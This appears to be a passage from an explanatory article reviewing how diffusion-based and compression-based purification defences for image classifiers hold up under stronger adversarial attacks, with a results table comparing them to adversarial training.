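The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the denoiser, trained on natural images, is meant to restore only what belongs in a natural image. But the noise probably doesn't mask the perturbation. With α = 0.9 and pixels from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, ten times a perturbation of 8/255. In the linear account, however, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image moves a score about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size. Noise ten times as large would therefore move the score only about a fifth as far as the perturbation does, so the defence would depend mostly on the denoiser.

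Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the image's content, and the denoiser may then produce a convincing image of the wrong class. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was highest at a moderate noise level, while accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as the noise grew.

### Why purifiers are hard to test

Diffusion purification combines two of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found, randomness and a long chain of computation.

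Computing an exact gradient through 100 denoising steps normally takes a lot of memory, because it requires storing the activations from 100 passes through a large network. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most developers of purifiers therefore computed gradients as if g left its input unchanged, and regarded this as the strongest attack available. The approximation works well for JPEG compression, but a diffusion model considerably changes even an image that has not been attacked. Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack as 86.1% with this approximation and 41.8% with exact gradients.

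A method called checkpointing makes exact gradients practical to compute. The attack stores only the image after each step, then recalculates the activations one step at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the computing time but stops memory use from growing with the number of steps. Checkpointing is easy to implement incorrectly, however. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation they examined, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

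The most striking case is MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. In the original test, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but the test software ignored the only path by which the input affects the result. With that path restored, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even when the system took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

When a defence is random, it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. If an adversarial image fools the classifier on 15% of independent passes, it will usually fail a single test but has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A majority vote over ten passes would almost always be right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single test understates the danger from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. Du and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that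 stopping at the classifier's first chance error overstates the attack's strength. When they retested images from the DiffAttack method over 50 passes each, accuracy was 61.6%, while the method's developers had reported 46.9%.

### Accuracy with exact gradients

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but they had approximated the gradient to save memory. With exact gradients, 100 attack steps and 20 random draws per step, Du and colleagues reduced accuracy to 45.69% for a single pass and 42.75% for the average of 50 passes. Averaging made the defence slightly weaker here because it makes the answer more consistent even when most passes are wrong.

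Kassis and colleagues separated the effect of the gradients from that of the scoring. Under the usual single test, better gradients alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% measured with an earlier full-gradient attack. With a WideResNet-70-16 and ten passes at every attack step, accuracy was 17.19% if one wrong answer counted as a successful attack and 39.45% under a majority vote. The 17.19% figure describes a system that lets an attacker retry freely. The majority-vote figure is a better measure of what purification can achieve, since an operator could adopt the vote by using ten times as much computation.

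The two groups used different code and classifiers, but their figures for combined passes are close, at 42.75% and 39.45%. With 510 and 256 test images, the sampling errors are about ±4 and ±6 percentage points, which alone could explain the difference. The samples are small because an attack can take days.

Energy-based purifiers lost far more accuracy. They repeatedly adjust the image to lower its value under a learned energy function. The version that Du and colleagues tested made 1,500 adjustments, and its reported accuracy was 54.9% under an attack that used approximate gradients. A version with smoother activation functions had an accuracy of 6.08% under an attack that used exact gradients.

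### Compression that invents detail

Learned image codecs are neural networks that compress and restore images. Some are trained to reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible. Others are trained to produce realistic images, and they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. Räber and colleagues found that realistic codecs are much harder to attack.

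The clearest evidence comes from two codecs, MRIC and CRDR, which can run at low or high realism. Comparing the two settings of one codec changes little besides realism, unlike comparing unrelated codecs. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, raising the realism increased accuracy under attack from 26.7% to 39.0% for MRIC and from 16.3% to 34.5% for CRDR. At 8/255, both reached about 21%.

Räber and colleagues argue that the invented detail obscures the perturbation and that gradient masking does not explain the result. Among other methods, they tried attacking through a second network trained to imitate the codec. But they usually ran PGD for only ten steps, compared with 50 to 100 in the exact-gradient tests of DiffPure, and PGD was the only attack they used on MRIC. Attacking a realistic codec may take a longer search, so the 39% figure could fall considerably.

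### What purifiers do to a perturbation

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them. They added random noise of 16/255 to each pixel, up or down, and compared the purified results with and without it. Relatively few places in the output were almost unaffected by the noise. More often, the output shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered the pixel. Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack, but a purifier that cannot undo random noise is unlikely to undo a perturbation designed to survive purification.

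The places that stayed sensitive also overlapped between purifiers as different as JPEG and DiffPure. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial images using a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and a budget of 4/255, then tried the images on eight other purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. The images fooled the system 63.6% of the time with DiffPure, 82.2% with JPEG and 80.4% on average, counting the network without a purifier. An ordinary attack on the classifier alone fooled the DiffPure system only 6.0% of the time. Keeping the purifier secret, or switching between several at random, would therefore offer limited protection against an attacker who knows the classifier.

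*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the robustness of diffusion purifiers to randomness. The study gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use, and concluded that these purifiers mainly evade effective attack directions and have little ability to remove perturbations. A defence can legitimately rely on secret random numbers, so this finding doesn't invalidate the accuracy that remains under attack. But randomness protects the classifier differently from adversarial training, which makes the network itself less sensitive to perturbations.

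### Comparison with adversarial training

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Du and colleagues ran the tests that average 50 passes. Kassis and colleagues ran the tests with majority votes and low-frequency changes, and Räber and colleagues ran the compression tests. The last two rows show the adversarially trained networks of Bartoldson, Xu and their colleagues.

| Defence and classifier | Images and budget | Attack | First reported | Retest or latest |
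|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack's PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 passes | 70.64 | 42.75 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, exact gradients, majority of 10 passes | – | 39.45 |
| Energy-based, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack's PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 passes | 54.90 | 6.08 |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 passes | 40.93 | 22 |
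| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 passes | 44.39 | 34 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, exact gradients, majority of 8 passes | – | 29.69 |
| JPEG, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Adaptive PGD | – | 5.19 |
| MRIC at high realism, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | – | 39.00 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, perceptual limit | Low-frequency changes, majority of 128 passes | – | 2.73 |
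| DiffPure, adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, perceptual limit | Low-frequency changes | – | 0.78 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 73.71 |
| Adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | Shortened AutoAttack | – | 58.3 |

With DiffPure, a classifier that was not trained on adversarial examples has about 40% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, whereas an undefended classifier has none. This is close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and DiffPure is more accurate on unaltered images (93.3% against 87.1%). But a later network by Bartoldson and colleagues is slightly more accurate than DiffPure on unaltered images (93.68%) and far more robust.

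Newer purifiers may do better. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy for their purifier on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, with about one second of computation per image. Xu and colleagues' network has clearly higher accuracy, although Nguyen and colleagues call their result a record for both purification and adversarial training. Their purifier adds extra noise partly to mislead white-box attacks, so an independent retest with exact gradients is especially important.

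### Unfamiliar attacks and robust classifiers

Supporters of purification argue that adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation, while a purifier learns only what natural images look like and so is not tailored to any particular attack. Results for L2 perturbations give this some support. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% accuracy for DiffPure, averaged over 50 passes. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 70.90% at the same budget, but under a different attack.

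The argument fails for images unlike the purifier's training data. Du and colleagues trained a related diffusion purifier on other datasets and tested it on CIFAR-10. Training on CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10's images, gave 37.89% accuracy under attack, about the same as training on CIFAR-10 itself. Training on an unrelated dataset called FOOD gave 7.65%.

Cleaning also fails against perturbations that look natural. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that gives every pixel its own smoothing filter, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Like the attacker who raises both pixels in the two-pixel example, it makes changes that cleaning leaves in place. The attack is limited by a perceptual distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people, and has no pixel budget. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none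 on ImageNet. These figures are not directly comparable with those for 8/255, because individual pixels can change by more. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers have no accuracy left under this attack, and describes a new purifier that did substantially better in its developers' own test.

In principle, a purifier and a robust classifier should complement each other, since the purifier can shrink a perturbation and the classifier is less sensitive to what remains. In the only direct test among these studies, Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. The low-frequency attack left 0.78% accuracy, no better than with the ordinary classifier. However, neither defence was designed to resist that attack. A more informative test would use exact gradients at the usual budget of 8/255 and compare the combination with the robust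 classifier alone, but neither Kassis and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report one.
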